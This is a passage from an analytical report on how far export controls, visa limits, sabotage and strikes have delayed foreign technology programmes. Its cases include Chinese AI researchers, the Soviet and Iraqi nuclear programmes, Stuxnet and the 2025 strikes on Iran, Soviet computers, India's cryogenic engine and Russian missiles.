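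Whether visa limits delay China depends on what the blocked students would have done after graduating. Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that it could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who would normally begin graduate courses in science and engineering each year. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. If 80% of 4,000 blocked students would have stayed, the rule deprives China of 800 American-trained graduates a year and the United States of 3,200.

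The October 2022 chip rules restricted people more directly. According to Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, Americans need permits to take part in advanced chip production in China, under rules as strict as those for people who work on foreign nuclear or missile projects. *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, a forum summary written soon afterwards, quotes a report that American citizens in the Chinese chip industry had stopped work for fear of breaking the law. The disruption was immediate, but SMIC went on to produce denser chips. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the equipment controls because the rule took effect on one day for every advanced factory in China. Some engineers from other countries, including former ASML staff, also remained available.

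China now depends less on foreign training than it once did. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution, most of them for only a year. Other companies still have closer ties to foreign universities. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. According to a figure Abiri cites, 47% of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China. Visa limits can therefore affect where many of these researchers go next, but not how many China trains.

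### From patents and papers to months

An analyst could try to convert these results into time. A 9.9% loss equals about seven months of growth if the firm's patents would otherwise have grown by 20% a year, or about thirteen months if they would have grown by 10%. Both figures measure a delay in filing patents, and the delay in reaching a capability, such as making 5 nm chips, could be longer or shorter.

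One reason is that a shortage can lead firms to do more research. After the 2007 rule, Chinese firms spent more on research while importing less than half as much of the restricted goods. Some of that research presumably went into replacing goods they had previously bought, so their patent counts could rise even as their products fell behind.

Firms also file patents for commercial reasons. Cao and colleagues point out that a blacklisted firm may lose foreign customers and therefore its reason to file abroad, so its patents can fall even if its engineers are as productive as before. Counts of scientific papers have a similar weakness, since a researcher who fears an investigation may avoid foreign co-authors or publish less without doing less research.

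The studies are also hard to translate into a national delay because they estimate the effect on a typical firm, while a country reaches a capability when its best company does. If blacklisting halved the output of a hundred firms but spared the one closest to a breakthrough, the average effect would be large, but the national delay might be zero. A firm that depends on one irreplaceable machine could also get stuck at a given process node while its patent count barely changes.

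### Qian Xuesen and the Soviet experts

Historical cases have the opposite weakness, because historians can date when a country gained a capability but have no good comparison group. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The American government took away his security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communist ties, and kept him in the country for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date. It deported him in 1955, and the next year he became head of China's new missile research academy.

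Chinese media often say that Qian Xuesen's return brought the country's missiles and bombs forward by at least twenty years. Historians tend to be more cautious and describe his contribution without estimating how many years it saved. Iris Chang's biography, *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), stresses his work in organising the programme and training its engineers. China's first ballistic missile, launched in November 1960, was a copy of the Soviet R-2. Moscow had supplied both the missile and its drawings, so China would probably have reached that step at about the same time without him.

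Satellite launches give a rough check on the later years. China launched its first satellite in April 1970, two months after Japan, which did not have Qian. India launched its first in July 1980. Qian's return might have saved China up to ten years if it would otherwise have followed India's path, but almost no time if it would have followed Japan's. Neither country is a close match, since China spent heavily on military missiles and had Soviet help, but neither comparison supports a figure of twenty years.

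The Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb in 1957, broke the promise in June 1959, and recalled its experts in the summer of 1960, including more than 200 from the nuclear industry. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Two forecasts from the time suggest how much the loss of Soviet help delayed the test. In December 1960, American intelligence analysts thought China would most probably test a bomb in 1963, but possibly as early as 1962 or as late as 1964, depending on how much the Soviet Union helped. Measured against that range, the delay was between zero and two years. After the Soviet refusal in 1959, Chinese leaders expected to need eight years on their own, but they took five.

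By the time the experts left, China already had much of what it needed from them. *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Lewis and Xue Litai, describes how Chinese engineers finished the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which Soviet engineers had designed and largely equipped. The plant produced the uranium for China's first bomb. China therefore probably gained more time from Soviet aid before 1960 than it lost from the withdrawal, and the same recall in 1957 would have set it back much more.

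## Nuclear programmes under sabotage and attack

China's nuclear programme is one of several that other countries tried to slow. Such programmes are better than most cases for testing estimates of delay, partly because a first test explosion has an exact date. Where a government accepts inspection, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, also regularly counts equipment and measures stocks of material. Archives sometimes open later and show what a government was really doing.

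Many of the estimates concern enriched uranium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders linked in groups called *cascades*, raise the share a little at a time. Most of the effort comes at the start, so a country with uranium enriched to 60% has already done most of the work needed to reach 90%.

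*Breakout time* is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, about 25 kilograms at 90%. It excludes the time needed to design, assemble and test the weapon. Before June 2025, American intelligence put Iran's breakout time at one to two weeks and thought a deliverable weapon would take at least three months, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. These estimates start from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, and American analysts did not think it had decided to.

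### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

Estimating a delay requires forecasting what a rival would have done without the intervention. The Soviet case shows how wrong forecasts of a rival's programme can be, even when the forecasters know the technology better than anyone. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The table uses forecasts collected in the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and the CIA historian Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

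| Forecaster | Date | Predicted bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | Oct 1945 | 1951 | Two years too late |
| Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | Nov 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in secret | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | Dec 1945 | About the end of 1947 | Nearly two years too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 | About two years too late |
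| CIA | Oct 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Four months to four years too late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | Nearly four years too late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 | Up to 17 months too late |

The CIA's forecast got worse as its analysts learned more. They repeated the mid-1953 date for a Soviet bomb five days before the first Soviet test, and again three days before President Truman announced it, according to the National Security Archive. Gordin finds that individuals with more access to secrets also tended to give longer forecasts. Groves knew that the United States and its allies controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry.

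CIA analysts assumed that Washington and London were slowing the Soviet bomb programme by buying up high-grade uranium ore abroad and restricting exports of equipment that could help process it. Steury thinks this assumption probably explains why the CIA's forecast for the first Soviet bomb slipped to 1953.

American analysts had evidence that the Soviet bomb might come sooner than they estimated. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and the shipments implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw that this much calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But they trusted prewar geological surveys,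 which indicated that the Soviets had too little ore for reactors of that size. They called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviets tested one four months before that date.

Gordin writes that the uranium shortage slowed the Soviet programme, so the interventions probably caused some delay, though much less than the analysts thought. Soviet engineers used ore that often contained only 1 to 2% uranium, and by 1946 they were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. Stalin could also force the economy to serve the project and take factories from Eastern Europe. American officials made a similar mistake about Huawei in 2025, when their estimate of its AI chip output left out much of the foreign silicon and memory it had obtained.

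The analysts also left out espionage. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, had passed on its designs, but the CIA believed until at least 1950 that this had not helped. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which implies a gain of roughly one and a half to three years. Either figure would explain much of the CIA's error, but the true gain may have been smaller. Gordin argues that uranium and industry held the programme back more than physics did, and stolen designs would have saved little time while engineers waited for uranium.

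### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Reactors can produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs instead of enriched uranium. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* disputes the usual claim that the attack may have kept Iraq from getting a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War.

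That claim assumes that Osirak was on the way to producing a bomb, which there is good reason to doubt. Reiter argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. According to USC Dornsife, the French government had also promised to shut the reactor down if it detected weapons work.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) revises the history of Iraq's programme using Iraqi sources that became available after 2003. Before the attack, Iraq's pursuit of a weapon had been "both directionless and disorganized". The attack triggered a new, secret weapons programme and forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Saddam Hussein set up the programme in September 1981, three months after the strike, according to RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012). Ten years after the attack, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon, despite gross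 inefficiency.

Because Iraq never built a bomb, historians can only estimate the delay by comparing two hypothetical dates, one with the attack and one without it. If Saddam would otherwise have let the programme drift, the attack brought an Iraqi bomb closer. If he would have ordered a full effort anyway, perhaps because of his war with Iran, the attack delayed the bomb by closing off Iraq's easier route. The political scientist Richard Betts, quoted by RealClearWorld, sees no evidence of delay and thinks the attack may have sped up the programme. In a passage quoted by Carpenter and Grufman, Braut-Hegghammer calls the effects mixed but considers the most important one to be "a transformation and intensification of Iraq's efforts".

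The evidence favours Braut-Hegghammer's reading, because the programme grew soon after the strike. But outsiders could not have known this at the time. Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024) notes that Iraq hid its new facilities and that the details came out only after the 1991 war. For a decade, an analyst who looked only at the ruined reactor would have concluded that the strike had set the programme back lastingly.

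### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It damaged or destroyed centrifuges by changing their speeds, and it sent the operators false readings so that they could not find the cause, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The troubling Stuxnet effect*. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010.

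Estimates of how long the Stuxnet worm delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from five years or more to less than zero, meaning that the worm sped the programme up. The security company Kaspersky Lab said that the worm might have set back Iran's progress towards a weapon by "five years or more". In June 2012 David Sanger of The New York Times reported that internal Obama administration estimates put the setback at 18 months to two years.

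The main evidence of Stuxnet's damage at Natanz comes from the IAEA's centrifuge counts. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009, and by February 2010 Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Albright, Brannan and Walrond inferred in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that these machines had broken, since Iran replaced them and the losses exceeded the usual rate of breakage. The inspectors did not see Stuxnet break any machine, so the link to the worm rests on its code and the timing of the losses.

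Losing 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges cuts a plant's capacity by 11%. If Iran took six months to replace them, it lost about three weeks of output. Iran also switched off many working cascades for months while it looked for the fault. If half the plant had stood idle for six months, Iran would have lost three months of output. The destroyed centrifuges therefore can't account for a five-year delay unless Iran could not replace them.

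Albright's organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security, estimated that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges, according to a report quoted by the Iran Times. Iran had already used about 10,000, including 1,000 lost to ordinary breakage. The 1,000 that Stuxnet destroyed would then have been equal to between a fifth and a half of the number Iran could still build. But by the time of the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had about 18,000 IR-1s installed at its two enrichment plants, so the estimate was too low.

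The institute cautiously concluded that the worm had delayed the Natanz plant in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Figures from the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) also suggest that the plant recovered. By autumn 2011, the ratio of enriched uranium coming out of Natanz to raw uranium going in was about the same as in summer 2009, just before the attack.

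Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, called the evidence that Stuxnet had any impact circumstantial and inconclusive in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She relied on the IAEA's inventories, which showed that enrichment at Natanz had increased every year, including while the worm was active. In her view, Stuxnet was "of net benefit to Iran". According to the summary in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she argued that it taught the Iranians to protect their plants better and let them work in peace while the rest of the world believed that the programme had stalled.

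Rising output at Natanz does not rule out a delay, because output might have risen faster without Stuxnet. Barzashka conceded this but still said there had been "no setback". Her data rule out a collapse at Natanz and make a delay of several years implausible, but they can't distinguish no delay from a delay of a few months. Her claim that the attack benefited Iran overall is harder to support, because it depends on how carefully Iran would have guarded its plants otherwise.

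Intelligence agencies said Stuxnet had undoubtedly slowed production, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013). In a 2015 opinion piece for The Christian Science Monitor, Jeff Landale and Sascha Meinrath saw strong reasons to believe that the worm had delayed enrichment long enough for negotiators to reach that year's nuclear deal, but added that nobody could know until governments declassified the documents.

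The dates fit that argument poorly. The damage occurred in 2009 and 2010, the deal followed five years later, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing in between. The worm could have helped in another way, since Sanger reported that one of its aims was to persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. If Israeli leaders believed that Stuxnet had set Iran back by years, that belief could have allowed more time for talks even if the real delay was only months. Barzashka argues that the same belief was an advantage for Iran.

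Later sabotage at Natanz was physical. An explosion and fire in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, and another explosion cut the power in April 2021. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes how the 2021 attack was first reported as harmless, before Iranian officials admitted that it had damaged centrifuges. Within days of that attack, Iran began enriching uranium to 60% for the first time, which greatly shortened its breakout time.

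### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the complex at Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium and stored some of its enriched stock. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects the estimates that officials gave over the next ten days.

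| Source | Estimate | What the estimate covered |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked report | "Maybe a few months" | The programme |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | "Years" | Rebuilding the three sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Ability to build nuclear weapons |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | "Matter of months" | Resuming enrichment |
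| President Trump | "Obliterated" | The programme |
| Pentagon, 2 July | One to two years | The programme |

Gabbard and Grossi could both have been right, since Iran might restart a few centrifuges within months and still need years to rebuild three large plants. The Israeli commission's estimate held only if Iran could not access its nuclear material.

The day after the American strikes, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reported with low confidence that the centrifuges were largely intact, while Grossi thought it "extremely unlikely" that any at the three sites had survived. According to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, analysts could assess the buildings above ground from satellite images but could only speculate about damage below ground. The White House called the leaked DIA report "flat-out wrong" (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025, *Defense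 Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran’s nuclear*). It cited the weight and accuracy of the bombs, which show how hard the Americans hit the sites but not how long Iran would need to recover.

CSIS worked through two cases for Iran's breakout time:

- **Iran can still use its 60% uranium.** It needs about six weeks to install nine cascades of its advanced IR-6 centrifuges, then five to ten days to enrich enough for one bomb. Breakout takes one to three months.
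- **The strikes destroyed or buried Iran's 20% and 60% uranium.** Iran has to start again from uranium enriched to 2 to 5%. It needs six months to a year to make more centrifuges, ten to twelve weeks to set up cascades, and one to two months to enrich. Breakout takes at least six to twelve months.

In the second case, the steps would take nine to 17 months if Iran took them one after another, so the lower figure requires some of them to overlap. Both cases also assume that Iran has thousands of centrifuges hidden elsewhere. The IAEA has not monitored centrifuge production since early 2021, so nobody outside Iran knows how many it has.

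### Counting damage and timing the slowest step

Officials who counted wrecked plants estimated that Iran's nuclear programme had been delayed by years, while analysts who asked how soon Iran could make one bomb estimated months. Iran could make one bomb without rebuilding Fordow. It would need about nine cascades, by CSIS's figures, and about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, by the IAEA's, which is a tenth of its stock. The delay depends on which missing item takes longest to replace.

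Suppose, for illustration, that building the weapon itself takes four months. If Iran can start that work only once it has the uranium, the total time is the breakout time plus four months. If it can do both at once, the total is whichever takes longer. The table uses breakout times close to CSIS's, in months.

| Situation | Breakout time | Time to a bomb, one job after the other | Delay | Time to a bomb, both jobs at once | Delay |
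|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the strikes | 0.5 | 4.5 | – | 4 | – |
| After, 60% uranium usable | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 4 | 0 |
| After, 60% uranium lost | 9 | 13 | 8.5 | 9 | 5 |

The same strikes can cause no delay or a delay of more than eight months, depending on what happens to the uranium and the order in which Iran does the work. In the middle row, breakout time quadruples, but the bomb is not delayed if Iran can enrich uranium and build the weapon at the same time. An analyst who reported only the change in breakout time would find a large effect even in that case.

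The strikes may also have lengthened the work on the weapon. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that it hardly mattered where the uranium was, because the strikes had destroyed the plant at Isfahan that turned uranium gas into the metal a bomb needs. In effect, he was arguing that conversion to metal had become the slowest step. His argument holds as long as Iran has no replacement for the plant, and nobody outside Iran can be sure that it has none.

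Estimates of the delay also depend on how analysts expect Iran to recover. According to CSIS, Israeli analysts reportedly assumed that Iran would abandon the three sites and move elsewhere, while American analysts seemed to expect it to repair them. An analyst who bases an estimate on how long Fordow would take to repair will overestimate the delay if Iran is setting up cascades somewhere else.

### What outsiders knew by late 2026

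American intelligence agencies later settled on an estimate between the first extremes. Before the June 2025 war they thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards in about nine months to a year, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (May 2026). These ranges are total times to a bomb, so the delay is the difference between them, which is three to nine months.

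In May 2026, the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb was still nine months to a year, as it had been in July 2025, even though the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran again on 28 February. Most American strikes in that war hit conventional targets, and the enriched uranium probably lay too deep for American bombs. Because the estimate stayed the same, the earliest date for a bomb moved from between April and July 2026 to between February and May 2027. Unless Iran had begun to rebuild in secret, the strikes had by then delayed it by at least ten more months, provided it would otherwise have been building a bomb. Gordin found that forecasters similarly kept saying "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949.

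In March 2026, Gabbard gave two accounts of Iran's rebuilding. She told the Senate in written testimony that Iran had made no effort to restore its enrichment, and that the entrances to the bombed underground sites were "buried and shuttered with cement" (Hall and Schneid, 2026). At the hearing, she said that Iran had been "trying to recover from the severe damage" (Al-Monitor, 2026). President Trump had justified the new war by citing an imminent threat, which would be hard to reconcile with her written testimony.

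The uranium is still the largest unknown. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% before the 2025 strikes, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks 265 to 287 kilograms may lie buried at Isfahan, enough for six bombs, and up to 80 kilograms at Fordow, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The uranium is stored as gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and American intelligence reportedly believes Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening. If so, CSIS's shorter case is closer to the truth than its longer one.

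The deaths of the scientists may have made the delay longer than the estimated nine months to a year. David Albright, who runs the institute, told Reuters that the killings added significant uncertainty about whether an Iranian bomb would work as intended. Satellites can't measure that effect, and the estimates may not include it.

Iran's intentions are as uncertain as its stock. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R) reports no verified evidence, as of mid-November 2026, that Iran had moved towards a bomb. A former adviser to the supreme leader had suggested enriching uranium to 90% for propulsion, but this was not official policy. However, Iraq's decision to build a bomb after the attack on Osirak stayed hidden for ten years.

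Inspectors could count the centrifuges at Natanz within months of the Stuxnet attack, so outsiders could test claims about it. Inspectors have had no access to the bombed Iranian sites since June 2025 (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). The IAEA is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect (Reuters 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors would stay out until the war had permanently ended, and suggested that their requests might be a way to find out how well American weapons had worked.

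## Embargoes on computers, rockets and industrial technology

Outsiders may not learn for years how much the strikes delayed Iran, but several embargoes are old enough to judge. CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, ran the longest one. The United States and its allies set up the committee in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc, and closed it in 1994. Its fifteen members included Japan and most of NATO, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982).

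### The Soviet lag in computers

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates on which American and Soviet makers first delivered equivalent civilian products.

| Product | Soviet lag in years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 |
| Minicomputers | 4 to 6 |
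| Mainframes | 7 to 8 |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 |
| High-performance disk drives | About 10 |

Comparing dates of first delivery understated the Soviet lag. The analysts thought that accounting for quantity, quality and value for money would add about four years to the lag in mainframes. Soviet factories also made microprocessors in volumes a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the West's.

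None of these figures measures the delay that the embargo caused. Time had already reported a lag of three to ten years in the 1970s, when Washington blocked the sale of a $13 million American computer to Moscow. A country that followed the leader at a steady pace would show a lag that barely changed for a decade, with or without an embargo.

The CIA analysts blamed Soviet planning for the lag and did not list the embargo among its causes. Planners could not adjust when a design changed, so components ran short. Secrecy led institutes to repeat each other's work. Managers had quotas to meet and little reward for taking risks. Officials also feared that widespread computers would loosen their control of information.

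A factory in Yerevan that the Soviet Union bought complete from a Japanese company supports this view. The plant made plated-wire memory, an expensive type that resists radiation, and the Japanese company handed it over in December 1976 with extensive documentation. Its rated capacity was 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, about 4% of capacity, because Soviet metals were too poor. The Japanese company stopped making this kind of memory in the year it delivered the plant.

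Soviet leaders had also chosen to model their mainframes on IBM's and most of their microprocessors on American ones. Copying saved development costs, but no copy could appear until the original was on sale and engineers had taken it apart. The historian Chris Miller, in *Chip War* (2022), likewise blames the decision to copy for keeping Soviet chipmakers behind.

The embargo did more to keep the Soviets from using advanced computers than from making their own. Without it, they could have bought the newest American machines at once. In *Terms for Soviet access to Western computer technology* (1988), the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that the allies lifted the restrictions on a given technology after about five years on average. A Soviet institute that wanted to buy a computer was therefore delayed by about five years, or less if it could make do with a Soviet copy. The embargo had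 a stronger effect on supercomputers. An American company delivered the first commercial one in 1976, and the CIA expected no Soviet equivalent before 1985. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study, found few cases of successful smuggling and called American controls on these machines "effective beyond reasonable expectations".

Nobody can say precisely how much of the Soviet lag in making computers was due to the embargo and how much to Soviet planners. The CIA thought that complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West could narrow particular gaps, at least for a time, so withholding them probably slowed the Soviets somewhat. Asia Times points to China, which faced much milder controls and built up a large electronics industry. But unlike the Soviet Union, China also opened its economy to foreign companies, so the comparison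 can't isolate the effect of the controls.

### Computers that nobody could control

In the 1990s American officials rated computers in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required export licences for those above a threshold. According to Goodman and colleagues, such a rule makes sense only if some important military problems need fast computers, hostile countries are able to work on those problems, and governments can control the machines.

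To test the third condition, they estimated the performance level below which export controls could not work because too many companies sold too many small machines through too many dealers. They put that level at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and expected it to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

These figures give an upper limit on the delay. Military uses began to cluster at about 7,000 Mtops for weapons research, and at 10,000 Mtops for tasks such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles. On the forecast path, machines of 7,000 Mtops would be beyond export control one to two years after mid-1995, and machines of 10,000 Mtops after about three years. A country that lacked only the computer would have lost at most that much time. One that also lacked the programs or the engineers would have lost less time to the embargo,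 because it couldn't have used the machine straight away.

A later study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before. By 2002 the United States had raised the threshold for countries such as China to 190,000 Mtops.

### China's supercomputers after the Intel ban

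In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship processors for certain Chinese supercomputers, and then refused to grant one, as Intel confirmed to The Register (2015). According to the slides *International HPC Activities* by the computer scientist Jack Dongarra, the department blocked four Chinese institutions in February 2015, citing nuclear research. One was the military university that had built Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer.

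The university had planned to roughly double Tianhe-2's speed with newer Intel chips, but it designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, instead. The new chip took a little over two years to go from design to finished board, according to insideHPC's *China Upgrading Milky Way 2 Supercomputer to 95 Petaflops* (2017). The upgrade was only a quarter complete in September 2017, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017). The new machine first entered the Top500 in June 2018.

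The original date for the expansion is less clear. TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* gives 2015, and TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year* gives 2016. The ban therefore delayed this computer by one to three years.

The ban did not delay China's fastest computer. In June 2016 the Sunway TaihuLight took first place in the ranking at 93 petaflops (93 thousand trillion operations a second), using processors designed and made in China. The ban had come only 16 months earlier, and the Matrix-2000 took longer than that to develop. TaihuLight also came from a different organisation, which had already built a smaller machine with its own 16-core chip. Its engineers must have started before the ban, so the ban did not cause TaihuLight and could not have stopped it. The machine is therefore not proof that the ban backfired.

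The home-made chip had weaknesses that don't show up in the Top500 ranking. TaihuLight reached 74% of its peak speed on the test used for that ranking, but only 0.3% on a second test that depends more on fast memory. Existing programs ran poorly until programmers rewrote them. Ten people worked on one climate program, which grew from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000.

The ban did change China's later plans. Dongarra summed up the new policy as "Anything but from the US", and China decided that its next generation of supercomputers would use no American chips.

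### India's cryogenic engine

Cryogenic rocket engines burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives more thrust per kilogram of fuel than any other common combination. India's space agency, ISRO, needed one to launch communications satellites. In the late 1980s it estimated that building its own would take about 15 years and importing the technology five or six (Thakur, 2014, *Indigenous Cryogenic Technology*). It chose to import, and in January 1991 the Soviet company Glavkosmos agreed to sell it engines and the know-how to make them.

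Washington objected that the deal broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries. In May 1992 the United States banned trade with ISRO and Glavkosmos for two years (US State Department, *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups*, 1992). Russia then withdrew the know-how from the deal but sold India seven finished engine stages.

ISRO's chairman, U.R. Rao, played down the loss, saying in a newspaper report reprinted by Sikh Heritage Education that the first launch would slip by only two years, from 1995 to 1997. In July 1993 he told The Hindu that an Indian engine would be ready in about four years, while ISRO's engineers were privately saying ten. Work began in April 1994. *GSLV soars to space with Indian cryogenic engine* (Clark, 2014) reports that the first flight, in April 2010, failed when the engine ignited, and that the first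 success came on 5 January 2014. ISRO's earlier estimate of 15 years, made before the dispute gave it a reason to slant its estimates, was much the closest.

India struggled even though it had Soviet documents and finished engines to study. It lacked *tacit know-how*, the skill that people learn by doing and can't get from drawings. For example, engineers needed a long time to master vacuum brazing, the process used to join the engine's thrust chamber. The engine's pump was as difficult, because it moves fuel at about −253°C while being driven by gas at more than 500°C. The Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite in 1957, did not fly a cryogenic engine until 1987.

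The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* says India's success came two decades late and blames much of the delay on the denial of Russian engine technology. Two decades is close to the longest delay the dates allow. If the Russians had taught India to make the engine in the five or six years ISRO expected, India would have had it by 1996 or 1997, which makes the delay about 17 years. If the training had taken twice as long, the delay would be 11 to 13 years. Critics in Frontline also blame ISRO for abandoning an earlier engine project that they say would have given it the technology much sooner.

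The denial delayed India's satellite launches far less. The rocket first flew in April 2001 with a Russian stage, five or six years after the date planned before the deal collapsed, and the rest of the rocket accounted for some of that delay. The denial may have had no effect on the missiles that worried Washington, because liquid hydrogen boils away too quickly for a missile that has to stand ready. India's long-range missiles came to use solid fuel.

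### American satellites after 1999

In 1999 Congress put commercial satellites back under the export rules for weapons, after American companies had advised China on why its rockets had failed. Lawmakers feared this advice would improve Chinese missiles. The rule also kept American satellites, and foreign ones with American parts, off Chinese rockets.

China lost most of its foreign launch business for about six years. In April 2005 a Chinese rocket launched Apstar 6, which the French company Alcatel had built without the controlled parts. China had already sent its first astronaut into orbit in October 2003, so the rule evidently did not delay the state's own programme much. The rule also gave European manufacturers a reason to do without American suppliers. Congress opened the way to relaxing it in 2013.

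### Russian missiles after 2022

On 14 October 2022, eight months into the invasion of Ukraine, three American departments said in the US Treasury's *Impact of Sanctions and Export Controls on Russia's Military-Industrial Complex* that, under their sanctions, Russia's chip imports had fallen by about 70% and production of hypersonic ballistic missiles had "nearly ceased" for lack of chips. The *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves* repeat both claims and describe Russian industry as "on life-support".

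By September 2023 American officials were telling The New York Times that Russia was making more missiles than before the war. In November 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence put Russian capacity at over 200 missiles a month, up to 110 of them ballistic (Terajima, 2026, *Russia has capacity to produce over 200 ballistic, cruise missiles per month*). Later that month the Ukrainian defence ministry said Russia made a ballistic missile every five hours (RBC-Ukraine, *One ballistic missile per five hours*), which would be about 144 a month, about a third more than the military intelligence figure of 110.

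Ukraine wants more air defences, so it has reason to stress the threat. But it counted 153 ballistic missiles that Russia fired in the month before the ministry's statement, and Russia could not keep up that rate for long without making more than a hundred a month.

The claim about hypersonic missiles is harder to judge. Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of Radio Free Europe, reports that Ukrainian intelligence says Russia has stopped making the Kinzhal, the best known of these missiles. But Russia kept firing Kinzhals for years after the American statement, and it may have stopped making them because it came to prefer other missiles.

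If the shortage did stall missile production as a whole, the stall lasted less than a year. The Treasury's statement describes front companies buying chips through Uzbekistan, Armenia and China, which explains how Russia recovered. The sanctions may still have raised Russia's costs and slowed the growth of its output.

### Goods that were slow to replace

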